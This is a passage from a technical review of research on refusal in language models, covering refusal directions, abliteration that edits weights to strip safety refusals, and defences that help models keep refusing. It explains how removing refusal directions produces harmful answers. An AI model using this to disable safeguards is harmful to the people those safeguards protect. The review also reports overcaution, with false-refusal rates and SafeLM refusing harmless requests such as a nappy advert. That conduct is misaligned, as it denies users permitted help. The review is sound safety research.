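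Prakash and colleagues compared full removal with no removal, so their results can't show whether the dormant features switch on abruptly or respond gradually. A sparse autoencoder could also make a gradual response look abrupt, because a feature's activation is exactly zero until its input passes a threshold. The true-or-false task involves a single word, and refusal may work differently. Weakening the active refusal features in small steps and recording the dormant ones at each step would show which happens.

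### Cones of refusal directions

The evidence that refusal has several dimensions is much stronger. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of taking a difference of averages. Adding such a direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests with little change to its answers to harmless ones.

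They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given N perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N, a cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0.

The researchers tested 256 random directions from each cone on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but more of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions. One plausible reason is that their residual streams have more coordinates (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, against 1,536 in the smallest), which leaves room for more distinct directions.

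A cone with several dimensions can come from a single mechanism with no backup. The toy model from the opening section has one signal, s = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, and refuses when s is above 2. A prompt at (2, 2) has a signal of 2.8. Removing the first coordinate lowers it to 1.2, removing the second lowers it to 1.6, and removing any direction between the two leaves at most 1.6, so the model complies in every case. Adding any of these directions raises the signal. They therefore form a two-dimensional cone for this prompt, although the model has only one signal.

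In another test on Gemma-2-2B, Wollschläger and colleagues removed several directions from the cone, one at a time, and took the most successful attempt for each prompt. With few attempts, this worked better than the same number of random attempts with a single direction, so different directions seem to work on different prompts. A single signal could also explain this. In the toy model, a prompt at (1, 4) has a signal of 3.2. Removing the first coordinate leaves 2.4, and the model refuses, but removing the second leaves 0.8, and it complies.

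### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

Two refusal directions can affect each other even if they are perpendicular. Removing one direction, v, from an activation does not change the amount of the other, r, in that activation. But every later layer computes its output from the changed activation, and that output can contain more or less of r than before.

To test whether models hold backup mechanisms for refusal, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference of averages. They removed each direction in turn and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful prompts. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. Several perpendicular directions may therefore be different ways to disturb the same computation.

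They proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the other equally present at every layer, as measured by cosine:

cos(x, r) = cos(x without v, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x without r, v).

Here "x without v" is the activation at that layer when v is removed throughout the model. The search penalised departures from these equations at the last token of harmful prompts, so the directions it found are only approximately independent.

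The researchers found several such directions in each model they tested. Removing them one at a time produced harmful answers much more often than removing random directions, though each further direction was weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, removing them together worked better with every direction added, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual single direction. Removing several directions computed as differences of averages at different layers brought no such gain.

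Wollschläger and colleagues take this as confirmation that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The result is good evidence for distinct contributions but weaker evidence for parallel pathways. If each pathway were sufficient for refusal, the model should still refuse after any one is removed, but here each direction had an effect alone. A single decision that adds up several separate inputs would give the same gradual gain. The toy model's two coordinates are independent in this sense, apart from the change in the activation's overall length, and both feed one signal. The search also trained every direction towards the same target answers, which the researchers say may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

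### How many directions are needed

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, seem to contradict the cone results. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour in both directions, so control should improve with each added dimension up to that number and then level off. They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in three ways for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For safety refusals, one dimension already gave close to maximum control.

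The two results are compatible because Wollschläger and colleagues counted the directions that can control refusal, while Wang, Miehling and colleagues counted how many are needed to control it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues also found that distinct directions controlled refusal about equally well, as expected for directions inside a cone. In the toy model, removing (0.8, 0.6) ends every refusal, although (1, 0) and (0, 1) also work on some prompts.

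The number of directions that must be removed matters more for abliteration. If a model had two pathways in separate directions, each sufficient for refusal, removing one direction should not have been enough, so the result counts against such pathways in these two models. It can't exclude a small backup, because each setting had only 50 test prompts and refusals may have levelled off above zero. On Qwen, removing three or more dimensions also made the answers less coherent, so any remaining refusals would have been hard to attribute.

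Removing the safety direction had little effect, however, when the researchers told the models to refuse every request. Subspaces of up to five dimensions, built specifically for this kind of refusal, did not reliably control it either. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's answers became less coherent. These models evidently can refuse on instruction without relying on the safety direction.

This resembles the second route suggested earlier for the edited Llama-2 model, which complied far less often under its default system prompt. But removing the single safety direction was still enough when the instruction was to refuse only harmful requests. The instructed route seems to have sustained refusal only when the model was told to refuse every request, and ordinary tests of abliterated models do not include such an instruction. A poor estimate of the refusal direction therefore looks like the better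 explanation for Llama-2, although the models and instructions differ.

The number of dimensions refusal occupies may partly reflect how developers word refusals in training. In a case study of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the model's low-dimensional refusal to training examples that begin in the same few ways. These repetitive openings concentrated the training updates in a few dimensions. This supports Young's suggestion that varied refusal wording could explain why Olmo-3.1-32B resisted direction-based edits. That explanation would not require an additional safeguard in the model.

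A one-dimensional refusal signal can still come from many components. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* traces the signal in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 to many attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The ten most important heads account for 45% of the attention heads' contribution, and it takes 67 to reach 80%. Removing one head would leave most of the signal, which might look like redundancy, but a single-direction edit of all the matrices that write to the residual stream would stop every head from writing the signal.

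### Recognising harm without refusing

A backup refusal mechanism would need to detect harmful requests after abliteration, and edited models may still be able to do so. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared three chat models' activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. When a model wrongly answered a harmful request, its activations at the first position mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the second they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. The first position therefore seems mainly to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

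The formatting tokens also affect behaviour. When the researchers left them out, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9% on Llama-3-8B and by about 15 to 17 percentage points on the other two models.

To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The correct answer to a harmful request was therefore affirmative, whereas models usually refuse such requests. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not, so the models still judged the requests harmful.

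They trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests but did not test abliterated models. The trained models began to comply with new harmful requests, while the harmfulness signal hardly changed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports an experiment on OLMo-3 that is closer to abliteration. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals on its test from 25% to zero. A classifier could still detect moral content in the activations with 100% accuracy, and the model's score on moral judgements was almost the same (0.73 versus 0.75). Moral content is broader than harm, so this is indirect evidence that the harmfulness signal survives such an edit.

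A harmfulness signal that survives abliteration may have no remaining way to cause a refusal, so it is not by itself a backup. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3-8B refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, but that model's refusal mechanism was intact. Repeating the experiment on an abliterated model would test this more directly. If refusals returned, the signal must still be able to cause them through some route that the edit left open. Comparing activity along that route before and after the edit would then show whether it was a backup or had been working all along.

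## Models trained to keep refusing after an edit

Most of the models discussed so far were not designed to keep refusing after abliteration, so researchers could only infer why some refusals survived. Other researchers have trained models specifically to keep refusing after an edit. Their experiments show what lasting refusals look like when at least part of the cause is known.

### Longer refusals

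Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained models to explain their refusals. They suspected that abliteration works because ordinary refusals are short and nearly identical, which gives them a compact signature in the activations. Their training set pairs 4,289 harmful prompts with responses that give a neutral overview of the topic, explicitly refuse the request and give an ethical reason for refusing. It also includes 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Because writing such a refusal requires knowledge of the topic as well as a stock phrase, the activations behind refusal should be harder to separate from the rest.

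They fine-tuned three chat models this way, applied a single-direction edit to the original and fine-tuned versions, and asked each one 550 harmful questions. The table shows percentages before and after the edit. The last two columns are for the fine-tuned versions only.

| Model | Refusal, original | Refusal, fine-tuned | Coherent answers after edit | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
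| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

Refusal fell by 78 to 80 points in the original models but by only 3 to 9 points in the fine-tuned ones. The study counts every answer its judge labelled safe as a refusal, so some of these refusals could be incoherent text. Incoherent text can't explain much of the result, though. Even if all the incoherent answers from the edited Llama-2 (10.9%) were among the 92.7% counted as refusals, 81.8% of its answers would still be both safe and coherent. A second safety classifier gave similar figures, though it put the smallest model at 89.3% instead of 96.7%.

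The fine-tuned models were also trained on thousands more refusals than the originals, and the study has no comparison group trained on the same number of short refusals. Another experiment on Llama-2-7B partly fills this gap. After the model was trained further on ordinary refusals, it still gave harmful answers to 73.3% of requests once its refusal direction was removed. More refusal training alone therefore gives little protection, and the form of the refusals probably matters.

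The reason the form of the refusals matters is less clear. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions. They measured the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and found that the edit reduced it by 38% in the original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen but by only 13% in the fine-tuned version. The difference was smaller in Llama-2, where the reductions were 26% and 18%. The removed direction therefore accounted for less of the distance between the two kinds of prompt in the fine-tuned models, but this could also happen if the direction was badly estimated.

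The timing of the refusal could also make the estimate worse. An ordinary refusal begins with the first word, so the activations at the end of the prompt already reflect the decision to refuse. The longer refusals begin with a neutral overview before the explicit refusal, so a direction estimated near the end of the prompt may mostly distinguish two ways of starting an answer. If so, the edited models kept refusing because the edit missed the refusal signal, and they may have no more refusal mechanisms than before.

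Fine-tuning the models to give the new refusals lowered their MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points before any edit and made them slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The edit then damaged two of the fine-tuned models more than their originals, which fits the idea that refusal had become entangled with other abilities. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen lost only half a point on MMLU after the edit and still refused 90.9% of the questions, so refusal can survive an edit without much entanglement.

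The study did not test whether the fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests more often. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives some reason to expect that they do, because the longer refusals contain both refusal statements and reasons. In that paper, models trained on reasons alone made fewer false refusals than models trained on refusal statements or on both together, with safety datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

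### Training with the refusal direction removed

A more direct approach is to disable the usual refusal signal during training and train the model to refuse without it. DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), first estimates a model's refusal direction. It then fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests while projecting that direction out of its activations at random layers and tokens. When the direction is missing, the model can reduce its training error only by producing the refusal in another way, such as by rebuilding the signal in later layers or using different directions.

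In some examples, the method also gives the model the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and trains it to continue with a refusal. The training set has 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary ones and 500 harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

Xie and colleagues tested the finished models by removing a refusal direction, either one newly estimated from the model under test or the one from the original model. The table shows the percentage of 500 requests that produced harmful answers.

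| Model | Original | After ordinary refusal training | DeepRefusal, new direction | DeepRefusal, original's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5 | 83.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4 | 73.3 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

In Llama-2-7B, removing the original direction had no effect, but removing a newly estimated one led to harmful answers to 36.9% of requests. Training seems to have moved much of this model's refusal signal to a new direction. Testing only the original direction would have made the model look completely resistant.

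Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B resisted edits using either direction. Xie and colleagues also tried three other ways of building a refusal direction on Llama-3-8B, including two based on Wollschläger and colleagues' work on cones. With these methods, the original model gave harmful answers to between 47% and 91% of requests, and the trained model did so for at most 1.3%.

This is the closest anyone has come to deliberately building a second route to refusal. But Xie and colleagues did not look for a second route, so the trained Llama-3 may just as well have a single refusal mechanism that none of the five directions captures.

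The results depend heavily on how often the training removes the direction. Xie and colleagues chose each layer with probability p, then chose each token within those layers with the same probability, so at p = 0.5 each activation loses the direction about 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. The next table shows the results on Llama-3-8B for different values of p. The last column is the percentage of 200 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused when no direction was removed.

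| p | Harmful answers after removal of a new direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The row for p = 0 includes the training on bad starts, so that training does almost nothing to help the model keep refusing after an edit. Raising p to 0.3 hardly changes the model, perhaps because its usual way of refusing still works often enough during training. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the harmful answers nearly disappear. The exact rates are uncertain, since the main experiment reports 0.2% at p = 0.5 and this one reports 3.3%, but the drop is far larger than that difference.

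False refusals rise steadily with p, as they would if the training added a second source of refusal to the first. At p = 1 the model learns to refuse without the direction at all. The direction is present again in normal use, so both sources could push the model towards refusing a harmless request. The same pattern would appear if the training only lowered the model's threshold for refusal.

The training method works only with a suitable direction. When Xie and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer, or re-estimated the direction during training, the finished model still gave harmful answers to more than 75% of requests after abliteration. They found the re-estimated directions unstable. Removing a direction that barely affects refusal does not push the model to develop another way to refuse.

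At p = 0.5, Llama-3-8B scored 63.6% on MMLU, a knowledge test, against 63.8% for the original, and lost three points on school mathematics. The clearest drop was from 6.89 to 5.94 on MT-bench, which rates conversational answers out of 10. Ordinary refusal training produced a drop about two-thirds as large. False refusals ranged from 8.5% on a Mistral model to 30.5% on Gemma. They were lower than after ordinary refusal training on three of the four models, but Xie and colleagues give no rates for the untouched originals, so the total effect on false refusals is unknown.

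*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), which presented an earlier version of the idea, reported refusals on at most 0.1% of MMLU questions. MMLU is a poor test of false refusals, because few of its questions resemble harmful requests.

### Hiding the refusal direction

A model can also keep refusing after an edit because its developer has made the refusal direction hard to estimate. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, do this on purpose. Their method projects the activations on harmful and harmless prompts onto the difference of averages and measures how far apart the two groups are:

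separability = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances).

If the averages are 3 apart and each variance is 0.5, the separability is 9 / 1 = 9. If training brings the averages to within 0.3 of each other with the same variances, the separability falls to 0.09, and the two groups almost completely overlap. INSEP trains a model to reduce the separability while still refusing the harmful prompts it refused before and answering the harmless ones it answered before. An edit along the estimated direction then removes little that refusal depends on.

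The model must still distinguish harmful from harmless requests somewhere, or it could not refuse selectively. It may do so through a single mechanism that the difference of averages doesn't reveal. INSEP is therefore a deliberate version of the badly estimated direction in the toy model, and it shows that strong resistance to an edit does not require redundancy.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. INSEP had the best average score on all eight. The score combines harmful answers with coherence, directness, false refusals and general ability, so it is not a refusal rate.

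They also describe a defence by other researchers that adds a strong decoy signal, so that an edit removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place. The effect resembles that of the outlier coordinates described earlier. Someone who tested such a model without knowing about the decoy might mistakenly attribute its refusals to a backup mechanism.

Brugere and colleagues criticise earlier tests of defences for using at most one kind of abliteration and for scoring evasive or incoherent answers as safe. The first criticism applies to the study of longer refusals, although that study did measure coherence. Stronger edits have overcome some defences that withstood a simple one, so a high refusal rate after one kind of edit is evidence of resistance to that edit, not of lasting protection.

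### Varied openings

Labunets found a link between repetitive openings and low-dimensional refusal, which could explain why the wording of refusals affects how easily an edit removes them. The explanation concerns the first word of the refusal and uses stable rank, which for a set of vectors is their total squared length divided by the part that lies along their strongest shared direction. Stable rank is 1 if all the vectors are parallel, and 4 if they are spread evenly over four perpendicular directions. If 80% of the squared length lies along one direction, it is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

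In training, each example pushes the model's last-layer activation towards the first word of the target answer. The push is proportional to

w_r − Σ p_k w_k,

where w_r is the model's output vector for the target word r, and the sum is the average of the output vectors for all words, weighted by the probability p_k that the model currently gives each one. If every refusal starts with "I", every example has the same w_r, and the pushes point in similar directions. Different opening words give different pushes.

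The stable rank of the opening words is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common one. If 60 of 80 refusals begin with "I", it is 80 / 60 ≈ 1.3. If they are spread evenly over 16 openings, it is 16. The model's activations vary much less than in that evenly spread case. In the small OLMo-2 model that Labunets studied, activations on harmful prompts, measured from the harmless average, had a stable rank of about 1 to 3.

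In the most direct test, Labunets trained this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words for the refusals. Each training run stopped once the model refused at least 60% of the questions, and Labunets then removed one refusal direction. When the openings were more varied, the activations had a higher stable rank and removing the direction ended fewer refusals. Every run used the same questions, so differences in subject can't explain this.

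The experiment used only one 1-billion-parameter model and 40 questions. The runs needed different amounts of training to reach 60%, and the effect of removing a direction changed considerably during training. Labunets tested only the removal of a single direction and considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence. As with the cones of refusal directions, a higher stable rank doesn't necessarily mean that a model has more refusal mechanisms.

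This work may help explain the results for longer refusals. In the example that Abu Shairah and colleagues print, the longer refusal opens with the name of the topic, while the ordinary refusals open with nearly the same phrase each time. Their fine-tuning may have protected the models partly because it varied the first words, in which case the ethical reasons might be unnecessary. Comparing short refusals that have varied openings with long refusals that have a fixed opening would test this.

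### Does adversarial training add dimensions?

Training against attacks does not necessarily spread refusal over more directions. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a method that keeps updating a pool of attack prompts against the current model and trains the model to refuse them. They applied it to Mistral-7B and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. The attacks change only the prompt, so their success rates don't show how the models would respond to abliteration, which edits the weights.

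At several stages of training, Lan and colleagues looked for the direction that most influenced refusal, considering only directions whose removal hardly changed the model's answers to safe prompts. The table shows the adversarially trained model at each stage. Fixed attacks are the same throughout, while fresh attacks target the model as it is at that stage.

| Training step | Layer of best direction | Success of fixed attacks (%) | Success of fresh attacks (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) |
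|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 100 | 24 | 0.0 | not tested | 100.0 |
| 250 | 0 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 66.4 |
| 500 | 0 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 22.8 |

The best direction moved from a late layer to the first one, but the effective rank, another measure of how many dimensions the directions fill, stayed at about 1.24. Lan and colleagues conclude that the training reorganised refusal without adding dimensions. The move doesn't explain the model's resistance to attacks, because with ordinary fine-tuning the best direction had also moved to an early layer by step 50, yet the fixed attacks succeeded 50 to 59% of the time.

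The early resistance was also of little use because the model refused harmless requests too. At step 50, it refused every safe prompt in the test, and none of its answers to 60 everyday requests was partly helpful or better. At step 500, annotators rated 25% of its answers to the same 60 requests clearly helpful, but by then many attacks succeeded again.

The evidence against added dimensions is weaker than it seems. Lan and colleagues computed the effective rank from differences between averages over prompts, taken at various layers and token positions, which hides variation between individual prompts. Their measure might therefore miss different harmful prompts activating different refusal directions, which Labunets's measure could detect because it uses each prompt separately.

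It is also doubtful that refusal itself moved to the first layer. Some late-layer directions still separated harmful from safe prompts, but removing them now affected safe prompts too much to meet the selection rule. Abliteration is meant to reduce refusals, but removing the three leading directions at the first layer at step 500 increased them. Refusals of safe prompts rose from 22.8% to 96.8%, and the share of clearly helpful answers fell from 25% to 3.3%.

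At step 50, removing three directions instead cut refusals of safe prompts from 100% to zero. But the model then gave empty or nonsensical answers to all 60 everyday requests in the separate set, so it had not become more willing to help.

Lan and colleagues argue that redundancy would require the model to keep refusing harmful requests after one direction is removed, while remaining useful on harmless ones. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The edited 3-billion-parameter Qwen with longer refusals comes close to meeting it, but a poorly estimated direction could explain that result.

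*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examined training that disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Layer 14 remained the most effective place to remove refusal, and the first two components accounted for 54% and 20% of the refusal representation. In all three models, the direction estimated from the trained model suppressed refusal better than the directions from the two other versions, so adversarial training can make a refusal direction easier to find. Xie and colleagues found that this kind of training gave Llama-3-8B almost no protection. After removal, the trained model gave harmful answers to 91.0% of requests, compared with 92.5% for the original.

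### Training in several stages

Young (2025) compared abliteration tools and suggested that multi-stage safety training spreads safety more widely through a model. This suggestion is based on differences between a few models, which vary in more than the number of training stages.

In Labunets's tests of OLMo-2, by contrast, refusal became easier to remove as training went on. The Allen Institute for AI published versions of this 1-billion-parameter model after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and each of two rounds of reinforcement learning. The last four versions each refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts, but removing one direction ended far fewer refusals after supervised fine-tuning than after any later stage.

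The refusal directions and their stable ranks hardly changed between these versions, so a wider or narrower spread doesn't explain the difference. Each stage also used different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding a stage. Still, it is one of the few comparisons within a single model, and it doesn't support the multi-stage explanation. The survey by Hadetskyi and colleagues also doesn't support it, because the models that lost the most refusal were those trained with direct preference optimisation, which is usually a later stage.

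Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, ran a more controlled comparison of training methods, though not of training stages. They started from the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways: on example answers, on example answers with written reasoning about safety, and on preferences between answers. They then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to see which parts of each model affected refusal.

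The same training method distributed the effect differently within different models. Training on example answers gave one attention head a dominant role in Llama but spread the effect fairly evenly over many parts of Gemma. Preference training also spread it evenly in Gemma, whereas training with reasoning made it uneven. In Qwen, MLP layers mattered much more than attention heads under all three methods. Someone comparing models from different developers could easily mistake such differences in design for an effect of training.

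Nguyen and colleagues could not fully match the data across methods, since preference training used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000. When they reran one unchanged model, its responses to 7% of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. They did not abliterate the models, so their results don't show which arrangement best preserves refusals after an edit.

A proper test of the multi-stage claim would require training two copies of the same pretrained model on the same safety data, one in a single stage and the other in several, and then abliterating each repeatedly. The repeats are necessary because, as Young found, randomness in the search alone can change refusal rates considerably.

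### Safety learned in pretraining

Some models refuse before any safety training, so later training starts from different refusal rates in different models. Nguyen and colleagues counted refusal phrases in answers to 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Among the pretrained models, Qwen3-8B refused 17.2% of the prompts, Llama-3.1-8B 6.0% and Gemma-2-9B 0.4%. One source may be chat models' refusals in the pretraining text. In Labunets's study, the pretrained OLMo-2 hardly refused, and removing its estimated refusal direction made almost no difference.

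Developers can also put safety data into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of such data. The data includes text filtered for safety, unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary material, dialogues with refusals, and tags that mark harmful content. If a model learns about harm in all these forms, its refusals may depend on more than a stock response added at the end of training.

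Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested six of these models and four widely used ones on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after removing one direction from the activations. The model trained with all the ingredients refused most of the harmful prompts before and after the removal. Rewritten text combined with either tags or refusal dialogues also gave good protection. The model with filtered and rewritten text alone had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts beforehand but answered many of them afterwards, so a high initial refusal rate didn't predict how well refusals would survive.

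Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but none of the six models was trained that way. The refusal dialogues always came with filtered and rewritten text, and that combination held up well. The results better support the conclusion that adding refusals or tags to rewritten text helped against this particular edit.

The edit itself may have been weak. According to the paper, the researchers centred the harmful and harmless activations on their own averages, then took the direction along which the combined set varied most. This centring removes the difference between the averages, which the standard edit uses. The resulting direction could mainly reflect variation in subject or style. The edit reduced refusals in several models, including Llama-3.3, but had no effect on Qwen3, although other edits have removed most refusals from Qwen3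 models. A weak edit could also explain the refusals that remained in the safety-pretrained models.

Other results suggest that pretraining data does have a lasting effect. In *Safety Pretraining*, models with richer data mixtures were harder to attack after further training on harmless mathematics problems, and adding moral education data produced the biggest gain. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular safety reflections to pretraining text. The success rate of attacks on the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, fell from 9.89% to 2.92% with one version of the method and to 1.01% with another. Neither result measures resistance to abliteration.

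Training a model to be cautious this early can also make it refuse too much. *Beyond Safe Data* gives two examples from SafeLM, the model from the *Safety Pretraining* project. SafeLM refused to describe a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and to write an advertisement for nappies, on the grounds that the product was for children.
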